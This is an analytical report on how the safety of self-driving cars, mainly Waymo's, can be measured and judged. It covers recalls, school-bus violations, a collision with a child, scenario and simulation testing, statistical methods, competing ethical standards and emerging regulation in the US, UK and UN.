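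Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This reduces how often the cars encounter flooding but does not make them better at dealing with it. The remedy also depends on predicting where water will collect. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and further trouble with cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026).

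The Phoenix closures are the only incidents here that Waymo has clearly attributed to a recognition failure. A better detector would not have helped with the school bus defect that led to a recall or with the flooded road, because in both cases the car had already detected what it needed to.

### Waymo's appeal to its overall record

In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during those hours or planned to. The district says Waymo refused. When CBS News asked about the federal investigation, Waymo pointed to its fivefold reduction in injury crashes and said it had one-twelfth as many injury crashes with pedestrians as human drivers.

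That record is almost no evidence of how safely Waymo's cars behave around school buses. Human drivers pass school buses illegally about 38.4 million times a year, and vehicles injured 6,615 child pedestrians in the United States in 2024. Even if illegal passes had caused all of those injuries, there would have been one injury for every 5,800 passes. At that rate, Waymo's 25 violations in Austin would have injured 0.004 children on average. If each of its passes had been 100 times as dangerous, Waymo would still have had a 65% chance of injuring nobody.

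But Waymo can fairly use the same numbers to argue against a full pause. Suppose a quarter of the 4 million miles in the earlier example fell within the hours the district wanted to keep clear. At Waymo's overall rates, its cars would have had 0.67 injury crashes over that million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. If passengers had switched to human-driven cars, the pause would have caused about three more injury crashes. IIHS had too little data to confirm that Waymo does better than human drivers in Austin, but even a tenth of that benefit would be far larger than 0.004 injuries.

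As alternatives to a full pause, Koopman suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used the apps that track school buses to keep the cars away from the buses. Either would have removed much of the danger and kept most of the service running. Waymo's crash record is a reasonable argument against taking every car off the road for eight hours a day, but not against these less disruptive precautions.

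On the freeways, Waymo can't make even this argument until it has a comparison with human drivers there.

### Whether violations predict injuries

A violation rate, like a crash rate, needs a measure of exposure. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing the cars' violations by their encounters would give a violation rate. A fair comparison with human drivers would also need the number who stop properly, which the annual survey doesn't record. School Transportation News reports that Michael Hout, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, has called for data on legal stops, routes and times of day.

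The next step would be to check whether places with more illegal passes per stop also have more injured children. Most of the evidence would have to come from human drivers, because Waymo has too few injuries to show a pattern. Without such a link, a count of violations can mislead. One reader replied to Koopman that almost everyone commits ten or more driving violations a day, such as speeding or rolling through stop signs, and that most of these hurt nobody. Austin's log of 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023 has a similar weakness, because it combines collisions and near misses with blocked traffic.

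Even a strong link among human drivers might not hold for Waymo. A person who drives past a school bus may not have noticed it, and someone who misses a large yellow bus could easily miss a child. A Waymo with the recalled defect had detected the bus, and the company says its sensors were working normally as it drove past. That probably makes each pass less dangerous than a distracted driver's. But children can step out from behind a bus, where the car's sensors may not detect them.

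The danger then depends heavily on speed. With the reaction time and braking used in the earlier examples, a car passing at 5 mph would stop within about a metre. At 25 mph it would need 12 metres, so it would hit a child who stepped out closer than that. In the first known case of the recalled defect, the car slowed to 5 mph before driving on.

Records of violations would be more informative if they included the car's speed and its distance from any children. An advocate quoted in School Transportation News has suggested adding near misses to the annual survey as a separate category. Austin's videos already allow a rough version of this, since children were visible in seven of the first 22 that showed a Waymo passing a bus.

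## Testing a weakness directly and adding the result to the crash record

Engineers on a test track can park a school bus in front of a Waymo as often as they like, while the cameras on Austin's school buses record a Waymo only when one happens to come along.

Testing a weakness directly can require far less driving than waiting for it to appear on the road. Suppose a situation arises once every 10,000 miles, and engineers want to show that the car fails in no more than one encounter in 1,000. By the rule of three, about 3,000 tests without a failure would show this with 95% confidence. On the road, the car would have to drive about 30 million miles to meet the situation 3,000 times, and somebody would have to check those miles for failures that hurt nobody. If only one failure in 100 causes an injury and the record contains only injuries, the car would have to drive about 3 billion miles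 without causing one to establish the same limit.

The tests must resemble real encounters. A car might pass all 3,000 tests with an adult dummy in ordinary clothes. But if 5% of the people it meets on the road wear something it recognises badly, and it fails with one in 20 of them, its real failure rate is at least one in 400, two and a half times the limit the tests seemed to establish. IIHS's ordinary night test missed the problem with reflective strips for the same reason. Running one simulated encounter 3,000 times doesn't help either, because it is closer to one test than to 3,000.

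### Deciding what to test

Engineers usually start with a hazard analysis, in which they work out how a car could cause harm before it does. In one method, STPA, they go through each action the system can take, identify when it would be dangerous, and then look for what might make the system take it anyway. Doing this for pulling over after a collision could have led Cruise to test with a dummy in front of the bumper before the dragging crash. But STPA doesn't show how likely a failure is, and it depends on somebody asking the right question.

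*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo chose its tests for San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo combined types of road user, manoeuvre and road layout, dropped the combinations that couldn't lead to a conflict, and checked the rest against records of human crashes. It also compared the new areas with the Phoenix suburbs where it already operated. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in those suburbs, so Waymo added tests in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the road. Another new test has a person jump from the back of a double-parked lorry.

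Waymo then checked what was missing from its list. Whenever a test driver took over from the software on a public road, the company could simulate what would have happened if the driver hadn't. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict, and 106 of them (25%) matched nothing on the list. Almost half of the missing events involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added tests for the missing events, but the list still lacked a quarter of the reviewed collisions after years of testing, which is a good reason to doubt that any such list is complete.

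### From the track to the simulator

Waymo stages many of its tests on a closed track, using mannequins where a person would be in too much danger. Engineers record the car's sensor data and can later change the other road users' positions or speeds in simulation to turn a safe pass into a near collision. Each new version of the software then drives through the simulated scenes. For encounters too dangerous or impractical to stage, the simulator also generates the sensor data.

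Waymo tested its software for San Francisco and Phoenix on more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The software had to do at least as well as a model of an attentive human driver, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury. It met this standard, as required, in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, for vehicles overall, and for pedestrians and cyclists overall. Waymo counted a collision with a child as a serious injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury was at least 1.5%, compared with 10% for other pedestrians.

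The groups prevent good results with cars from making up for bad results with pedestrians. But each group's result is still an average, so a car could do badly whenever a small child steps out from behind a van and still pass if it did well enough in the rest of the group.

The tests also include little variation in how people and objects look. Kusano and colleagues explain that covering every possible appearance might require hundreds or thousands of times as many scenarios. Waymo instead runs separate tests of how well the car perceives different types of road user, and takes good results as evidence that it will react equally well to different versions of the same object. That assumption is sensible for cars of different colours, but the IIHS results for reflective strips suggest that it is risky for people's clothing.

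Because a simulator can also be wrong, Waymo checks this one by repeating about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software. It requires the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track does, so that any error in the total makes the software look worse. This is a good safeguard, but it compares only totals, so the simulator could still produce a false collision in one scenario and miss a real one in another. The check also works only with soft targets such as mannequins, so it can't cover crashes into real lorries.

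### Making rare dangers common

Most simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic. Rare-event simulation makes dangerous behaviour more frequent, then gives each resulting crash less weight to compensate. If *n* is the number of simulated runs, the estimated chance of a crash per run is:

$$\text{crash rate} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Here *c* is 1 if run *i* ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't, *P* is the probability of that run's events in real traffic, and *q* is their probability in the simulator.

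Suppose another driver runs a red light at one in 100,000 junction crossings. The simulator raises this to one in 10, so each resulting crash gets a weight of one in 10,000 to correct for the increase. If the car crashes five times in 1,000 simulated crossings, each time with a red-light runner, its estimated rate is one such crash in two million crossings. Ordinary simulation would need about two million crossings to produce one. Any error in the assumed real-world rate of red-light running carries over to the estimate. If drivers run red lights at twice the assumed rate, the true crash rate is twice the estimate.

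Henry Liu, the Michigan engineer who said he had seen no unbiased analysis of self-driving safety, leads a group that has built this method into a test outsiders can run without knowing how the car's software works. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two parts. The first resembles a driving-licence exam and checks skills such as responding to a pedestrian or merging into a roundabout. The second puts the car in simulated traffic, where rare dangers are made common, and estimates its crash rate.

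For the exam, the researchers grade each case by how hard the car must brake, using recordings of human drivers for comparison. They leave out trivial and impossible cases and concentrate on the hardest of the rest. The car fails a skill if it collides even once.

The test for a vehicle cutting in has 36 cases. On their own, 36 passes would only show that the failure rate is below about 8%. Liu and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion by assuming that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. This assumption is plausible when the cases differ in speed or distance, because a car that can stop from 30 metres can usually stop from 31. It is much less safe for recognition, where a car may pass a test with a person in one jacket and fail when the person wears another.

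The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), reports the results for Autoware.Universe, a free driving system that many researchers use. The system passed six of the 14 skills. The table gives some of the results.

| Skill | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 0% |
| Responding to a vehicle cutting in | 0% |
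| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 3% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that enters the lane | 71% |
| Responding to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 79% |

The pedestrian results resemble the Uber crash, in which the software predicted that people would cross only near a crosswalk. But the researchers had bypassed Autoware's perception system and supplied the true position of every road user, so its collisions came from what it did with correct information, not from failures of perception. The percentages also come from deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show how often Autoware would hit people on an ordinary street.

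In the second part, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. Its estimated crash rate was one every 330 miles or so, about 1,000 times the human rate. This shows that the test can identify an unsafe driving system without putting anyone at risk. It is little evidence about Waymo, whose system is probably far better.

It also found a fault nobody had been looking for. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around it and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular relative positions, so a fixed list of scenarios would probably have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after Liu's group reported it.

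The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers had adjusted the simulated drivers' mistakes to fit real crash data, which makes the close match less impressive. The match also doesn't show that the simulated drivers would react realistically to a robotaxi.

Liu's group also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving on a track, this time using the car's own sensors. In five tests a dummy vehicle turned left in front of the car, and in five others a child dummy crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The Tesla, travelling at about 20 mph, passed all ten. This is encouraging, but five passes with a child dummy are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. The researchers presented these tests as a demonstration of the method, not a full assessment of the car.

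### An attentive driver as the yardstick

Even a perfect driver can't avoid every collision, so a test needs a standard for how well the car should do. Waymo uses a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is watching the danger as it develops. The model estimates this driver's reaction time from recordings of real drivers. It then compares braking alone with swerving to either side and uses whichever works best, although a real driver would have to choose without knowing the outcome. Nobody drives this attentively all the time, so the standard is higher than average human driving.

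In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) applied the model to reconstructed fatal crashes. In 16 conflicts started by another road user, the model driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software reduced it by 93% and did better than the model in every case.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows what this comparison leaves out. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school and turned, empty, into the next street. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight, causing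 minor injuries.

KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, by Waymo's account, the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. Waymo also said its model showed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company called the difference a "material safety benefit" in a statement quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

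Waymo's figures are plausible. If both drivers braked at 7 m/s², a human who started braking only 0.3 seconds later than the robotaxi would have hit the child at 14 mph. But Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the model covers only what happens once the child is visible, not whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously. The imagined human therefore also starts at 17 mph.

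The starting speed matters a great deal. The table uses assumed reaction times of 0.3 seconds for the robotaxi, as in the earlier examples, and 0.6 seconds for the attentive human. The child appears at the same distance each time.

| Speed when the child appears | Robotaxi | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | Hits her at 10 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
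| 25 mph | Hits her at 21 mph | Hits her at 25 mph |

An attentive human at 12 mph would have done better than the robotaxi did at 17 mph. The robotaxi would have stopped in time from 15 mph, whatever the assumed reaction time or braking force, because braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph will stop one that starts at 15 mph within the same distance.

The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The Waymo could have left that zone at 15 mph and gently accelerated, so these figures don't show that it broke a speed limit. A human driving at the legal limit would have done much worse. William Riggs, the San Francisco researcher, told KQED that Waymos, unlike many human drivers, obey the speed limit in school zones.

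But obeying the speed limit isn't always enough. NHTSA notes in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) that other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and asks whether the car was appropriately cautious. Koopman told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school run or taken another route. The robotics researcher Missy Cummings asked Waymo to release its video. The NTSB's preliminary account, published in March, doesn't give a cause.

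Koopman is right about the limits of the model. Waymo showed that its car reacted well, but not that 17 mph was a sensible speed there. The public evidence doesn't show why the car chose that speed. It may have failed to recognise the other children, or it may have recognised them and decided that 17 mph was slow enough, which would be a planning decision.

Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a conflict and responding to one, and their study covers only responding. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, the Reference Driver, which it says can also anticipate risks and avoid conflicts. That could answer Koopman's objection, but the supporting research does not test the model on pedestrians. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with people in three conflicts,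 all between vehicles, so it did not cover a case like a child hidden behind an SUV.

Engineers could also test a car's caution without making anyone step into the road. They could send the car down the same street with and without child dummies on the pavement and compare its speeds.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case has to combine all this evidence, and two technical standards guide the work. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, such as when a working camera and detector miss a child. Developers who follow it reduce the risk from the dangerous situations they know about and search for those they don't. UL 4600, which Koopman largely wrote, sets out what a complete safety case for a self-driving car should address. The company must state its claims, support them with evidence, and keep checking them once the cars are in service, but the standard doesn't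 prescribe particular road tests or a maximum crash rate.

Waymo's published approach covers hazards from the system's design, the car's behaviour and day-to-day operation. Collision tests don't cover sensor failures, for example, or conflicts that the Waymo car itself starts, so the company examines those in other ways. One is to run new software on large amounts of recorded driving, which can reveal mistakes in situations that the old software handled well.

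A company could use the harm formula to combine several kinds of evidence about the risk its cars pose to children. Driving logs would show how often children appear near the road, and targeted tests would show how often the car fails to recognise them. Simulation would estimate how many of those errors lead to a collision, and injury research would indicate how bad the collisions would be. Multiplying these figures would give a predicted injury rate, which the company could compare with its crash record.

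Suppose a safety case had predicted one pedestrian injury crash per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars would then have been expected to have about 2.7 such crashes over 271.3 million miles, but they had seven. If the prediction were right, the chance of seven or more would be only about 2%, so the company would need to find out which of its figures was wrong.

The crash record can't check a predicted rate of child deaths in the same way, because there are too few deaths. But a company can still check the steps that lead to a death. If tests suggested that the car detects one child in 1,000 too late, and its driving logs show one in 100, the safety case is wrong even if nobody has been hurt. Traffic violations can also show that a safety case is wrong. Waymo presumably assumed that its cars would wait for school buses, and the first few tickets in Austin were enough to disprove that.

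### Turning test results into miles

Bayesian methods can combine test results and miles driven in one calculation. They start with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and update it as evidence arrives. But nobody can justify a precise probability for every possible death rate.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied to self-driving cars in 2020, requires much less from the assessors. They might only have to say that, after all the testing, they are 90% confident the death rate meets some goal. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that makes the car look worst.

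Let *θ* be the assessors' confidence that the death rate is no higher than their goal, *ε*, and let *p* be the highest rate they would accept. In a simple version of the method, the worst prior puts the good possibilities exactly at *ε* and all the rest just above *p*, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is at least:

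$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

Suppose *p* is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, and the goal is a tenth of that. If testing justifies 90% confidence that the car meets the goal, the car must then drive about 76 million miles without a death to justify 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock, who used no test evidence, calculated that it would need 275 million.

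| Confidence from testing that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 70% | 214 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

If testing gave only 50% confidence, the car would need to drive more miles than in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, because the method assumes the worst case for everything the tests don't establish.

A single death could also eliminate the advantage. The calculation then needs a lower limit on the death rate, because a death rules out a rate of zero. If assessors assume that no car could be more than 100 times as safe as human drivers, and they start with 90% confidence, one death raises the required distance from 76 million to about 496 million miles. For Waymo, assessors would have to decide whether to count the two fatal crashes described earlier, which its cars apparently didn't cause.

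The result therefore depends heavily on the starting confidence, and an assessor who starts at 95% needs no miles of driving. The starting confidence deserves as much scrutiny as the crash count. Cruise's estimate of how often its cars might hit a child shows how hard such figures are to justify.

### Who marks the tests

At present, the companies largely judge this evidence themselves. Waymo wrote its 13,000 scenarios, built the model driver and set its reaction time. It also interprets the results. In one group of tests with pedestrians crossing, a new version of the software had more collisions than the old one. Kusano and colleagues found that the new version braked earlier and harder, whereas the old one braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The software still met the standard, so Waymo made no changes. That may well have been the right decision, but an outsider would have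 to rely on the company's judgement.

Waymo deserves credit for publishing the example and for reporting that its list had missed a quarter of the collisions it reviewed. Its engineers know the system better than any outsider could. But they have an interest in the car passing, and they may overlook the same dangers in designing the tests as in writing the software.

Independent testers could reduce both problems by choosing cases the company hasn't seen. The traffic in Liu's simulated town changes on every lap, so a developer can't tune the software to pass a known list of cases. To test recognition this way, testers would need realistic sensor data instead of the true positions Autoware received. They would also need a company willing to submit its cars, or a regulator able to require it.

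## Which standard of safety should decide

Independent testers would still need to know what result counts as safe enough. The three standards in common use are positive risk balance, a rule that no group may end up worse off, and absence of unreasonable risk. The same cars can meet one standard and fail another.

Suppose a fleet kills 500 people over a distance in which human drivers would kill 1,000. Its cars drive better than people almost everywhere, but they sometimes fail to recognise a small child beside a parked car, so they don't slow down. Suppose also that the figures in the table are exact, although nobody could measure them so precisely.

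| People killed | Human drivers | The fleet |
|---|---|---|
| In or on vehicles | 820 | 400 |
| Adults on foot | 160 | 40 |
| Children on foot | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

### Fewer deaths overall

The fleet easily achieves a positive risk balance, because it halves the total. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces this standard to a German government ethics commission, which wrote in 2017 that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving. The commission added that if they do, risks that no technology can avoid may be acceptable. The fleet's danger to children could be acceptable under this standard only if engineers could not remove it.

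Two RAND researchers, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, made a well-known argument for deploying self-driving cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes their model of American road deaths in 500 possible futures. Introducing the cars early saved more lives than waiting in most of these futures in the short term, and in all of them in the long term.

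In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, drive 80% of American miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, so they drive 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

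The difference is 520,000 lives, or 26,000 for each year of delay. Very few of them depend on the first cars being 10% safer. If such cars drove 1% of American miles, they would save about 37 lives a year at the 2016 death toll of roughly 37,000. Most of the benefit comes decades later, when much safer cars drive most of the miles, and in the model a late start postpones that too. This is a good argument against holding the technology back for 20 years, but a much weaker one against a company pausing for six months to fix a defect, unless the pause also delays everything that follows.

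Kalra and Groves also assumed that the cars would improve faster with more of them on the road, because the software learns from driving. Waymo's record suggests that such improvement doesn't require a mass launch. Its cars reached their low rate of injury crashes over a distance equal to about 0.008% of what Americans drive in a year.

A 10% threshold would also be hard to check. By a rough calculation, it would take about 32 billion miles of driving to show from deaths alone that a fleet is 10% safer than human drivers, and the fleet would kill more than 300 people over that distance. Using injury data would take much less time, but a different choice of human benchmark could easily erase a 10% difference.

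Kalra thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She reasoned that a backlash against a single crash could halt the industry, and that this might lead to the most deaths of all. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the study.

Koopman and Widen raise a different problem, which they call a risk subsidy. Suppose a new self-driving car is 10% safer than the average car on the road, but only because it has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. A person driving the same new car might do better than the software. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis of one supervised driving feature whose early users crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than with it off, though they still crashed much less often than the national average.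 The objection applies less to Waymo, whose insurance claims were below those for cars in general and almost as far below those for recent models.

The RAND comparison also counts deaths without regard to who dies. Even its first cars are safer than human drivers on average, so introducing them doesn't put today's road users as a whole at greater risk to make later ones safer. But introducing the invented fleet would put today's children at greater risk for the benefit of later road users.

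### No group worse off

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) recommended a stricter rule to the European Commission. Under this rule, self-driving cars must not increase physical harm overall, and no category of road user "should end up being more at risk of harm" than with conventional driving. The rule applies separately to each new model and each update, so a good average across a company's cars isn't enough. Reductions in pollution or congestion can't make up for more injuries either.

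The invented fleet may not break this rule. Bonnefon and colleagues give pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicle passengers as examples of categories. The fleet cuts pedestrian deaths from 180 to 100, so it fails only if children on foot count as a separate category. Koopman and Widen would count them separately, along with groups such as road workers, older people, people with darker skin and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing.

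Children could even be safer as a group. Suppose 100 of the 820 people killed in or on vehicles were children, and the fleet halved that number too. Then 50 fewer children would die in or on vehicles, and 40 more would die on foot. A child who goes everywhere by car would be safer, but one who walks to school would be in more danger.

Measuring safety for smaller groups of people reveals more hidden dangers but also produces more false alarms. A fleet would need to drive tens of billions of miles to measure its rate of child deaths, so regulators could not apply the rule to each software update by counting deaths. They would have to rely on tests, such as checking whether the new software fails to recognise children more often than adults.

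The moral case for the rule is that some people would be harmed so that others could benefit. Bonnefon and colleagues appeal to dignity, which they take to mean that nobody may sacrifice a person's basic rights, including the right to life, for other social goods. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines robotaxis that never kill their riders but triple the risk to pedestrians. Total deaths would fall to just over half of today's number, but people who couldn't afford a robotaxi would face a much higher risk of being killed while walking.

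But if the hypothetical fleet were kept off the road, another 540 people would die, all of them adult pedestrians or people in or on vehicles. The 120 adult pedestrians among them never agreed to share the streets with drunk or distracted drivers, just as the children never agreed to share them with the fleet. Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, made a similar point in 2016 when he asked how many lives the country might lose by waiting for perfect cars.

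A defender of the rule could reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. That is a good reason for a company to hold itself responsible for the children its cars kill. The distinction matters less for a regulator, which sets the rules for both human drivers and robotaxis and is responsible for the results.

Regulators can also allow the fleet on some streets and not others. Suppose all the extra child deaths happen on streets near schools, and those streets account for 5% of all other deaths, whoever is driving. Leaving those streets to human drivers then gives a better result by either standard. If the share is 20%, the restriction still protects the children but causes more deaths than it prevents.

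| Policy | Children on foot | Everyone else | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Fleet on every street | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| Fleet kept off streets with 5% of other deaths | 20 | 467 | 487 |
| Fleet kept off streets with 20% of other deaths | 20 | 548 | 568 |

The two standards conflict when the restricted streets account for more than about 7% of the other deaths. Below that, protecting the children also lowers total deaths. A software fix that made the cars recognise children properly would be better still, since it would remove the danger while keeping all the fleet's benefits.

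Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that governments might require self-driving cars to reduce existing inequalities as well as prevent new risks, for example by driving more cautiously around cyclists if cyclists suffer more harm than their share of road use would predict. By that reasoning, a fleet that killed 20 children, the same number as human drivers, but halved every other kind of death might still not be doing enough.

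### No unreasonable danger left in place

ISO 26262, as Koopman and Widen quote it, defines an unreasonable risk as one "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", which leaves almost everything to judgement. American practice uses more specific criteria: how useful the product is, how many people face the risk, how likely and how severe the harm is, and whether a safer design is feasible.

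The invented fleet would probably fail this test. The harm is as severe as it could be, and software in other cars can presumably recognise a child beside a parked car. The 500 lives saved are evidence that the fleet is useful, but they don't justify leaving a repairable defect in place. If nobody knew how to repair it, the decision would be much harder.

Koopman and Widen argue against relying on averages by pointing to how courts treat people. A driver who kills someone by running a red light can't use 40 years of good driving as a defence, and saving 1,000 lives doesn't excuse a person for a later killing. They want the law to judge a computer driver's conduct in each crash as it would judge a person's, and to hold the manufacturer responsible for that conduct.

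This argument is convincing about liability but less so about deployment. A court can make a company compensate a family for a death without ordering its cars off the road, and that may be the right outcome. The argument does show why a company can't answer a complaint about one dangerous behaviour by pointing to its overall crash rate.

Koopman calls a pattern of incidents with a common cause or type of victim a "risk hot spot". He points out that the industry already uses this idea against human drivers. When a company advertises that its software never drives drunk, it singles out a kind of crash that people find especially unacceptable, so it can hardly object when critics single out incidents involving robotaxis and school buses. Waymo itself doesn't treat its lower crash rate as proof that its cars are safe enough.

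Unlike an average, a standard of absence of unreasonable risk can miss a general rise in danger that has no specific defect behind it. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads might become much more dangerous, yet engineers might find no defect to fix, because the cars would show slightly poor judgement everywhere. Regulators recall cars for specific faults, and not normally just because a model crashes more often than others.

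Koopman therefore proposes a set of minimum requirements, all of which a fleet must meet. It should do no more harm overall than comparable human drivers, put no identifiable group at substantially greater risk, have no defect that would justify a recall, and obey the rules of the road unless it has a good reason not to. Once a fleet meets these and a few other requirements, he sees no reason to wait for perfection.

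He accepts that meeting every requirement might at first save somewhat fewer lives. In the example with 20% of the other deaths, 568 people would die instead of 500. That may be reasonable for a few months while engineers fix the software. It would be much harder to defend if the fix took ten years, or if the dangerous streets covered most of the city. The requirements work best when a company can meet them with a repair or a limited restriction, as it usually can with software.

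### What the law requires

American law comes closest to the third standard. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and no federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. According to Koopman and Widen, the agency has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall balance of risks in these decisions. Waymo therefore had to recall software because of how its cars handled school buses and flooded roads, even though it reported that they had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

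NHTSA could act against the invented fleet in the same way, without showing that its cars were worse than human drivers overall. A recall needn't sacrifice the fleet's benefits either, because the cars can often stay in service while the company updates them. But NHTSA commonly pursues a recall only after many complaints, and sometimes only after several people have been hurt, so children might die before it acted.

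State regulators can act faster, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways before anyone was hurt. Federal rules may also change. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how self-driving vehicles behave on the road.

Britain plans to judge self-driving cars before they enter service. According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles with two aims. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The first aim sets a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or distracted. The second resembles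 positive risk balance.

The UK government published ten draft safety principles on June 17, 2026. One of them, quoted in National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026), is to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" makes this looser than the European experts' rule. Tripling the number of children killed would surely breach the UK principle, but a 5% rise in child deaths might not if all other deaths halved.

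The invented fleet would make British roads safer overall, but it would probably fail the test of careful driving, because a careful driver slows down for a small child beside a parked car. The draft says that cars should be "considerate around" children and other people at greater risk. The lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne argue in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous* that the draft should be firmer here, because they consider this weaker than the standard of a careful and competent driver.

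The draft sets no maximum crash rate. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the trade body techUK welcomes the decision to base the principles on driving behaviour instead of numerical targets, but wants more guidance on how officials will apply them. Crash data will still matter after approval, because the government must assess how the whole self-driving fleet performs every year. Comparisons with human drivers should use similar places and circumstances and be representative of Great Britain, so Waymo's record in Phoenix would carry limited weight. The consultation closed in September, and Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect.

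A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving on June 24, 2026. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must also drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also let auditors examine how they manage safety, and must keep monitoring the cars in service.

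The regulation won't have the same effect everywhere. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries adopted identical rules under two separate agreements. Under one, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under the other, which doesn't provide for countries to recognise each other's approvals. A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

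Two bills in Congress would give American regulators more evidence before deployment. The BUILD America 250 Act, which a House committee passed by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026, covers commercial vehicles such as driverless lorries. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) says that manufacturers would have to show through a safety case that such a vehicle performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. The bill would also require a human operator on board any vehicle carrying mainly children, such as a school bus.

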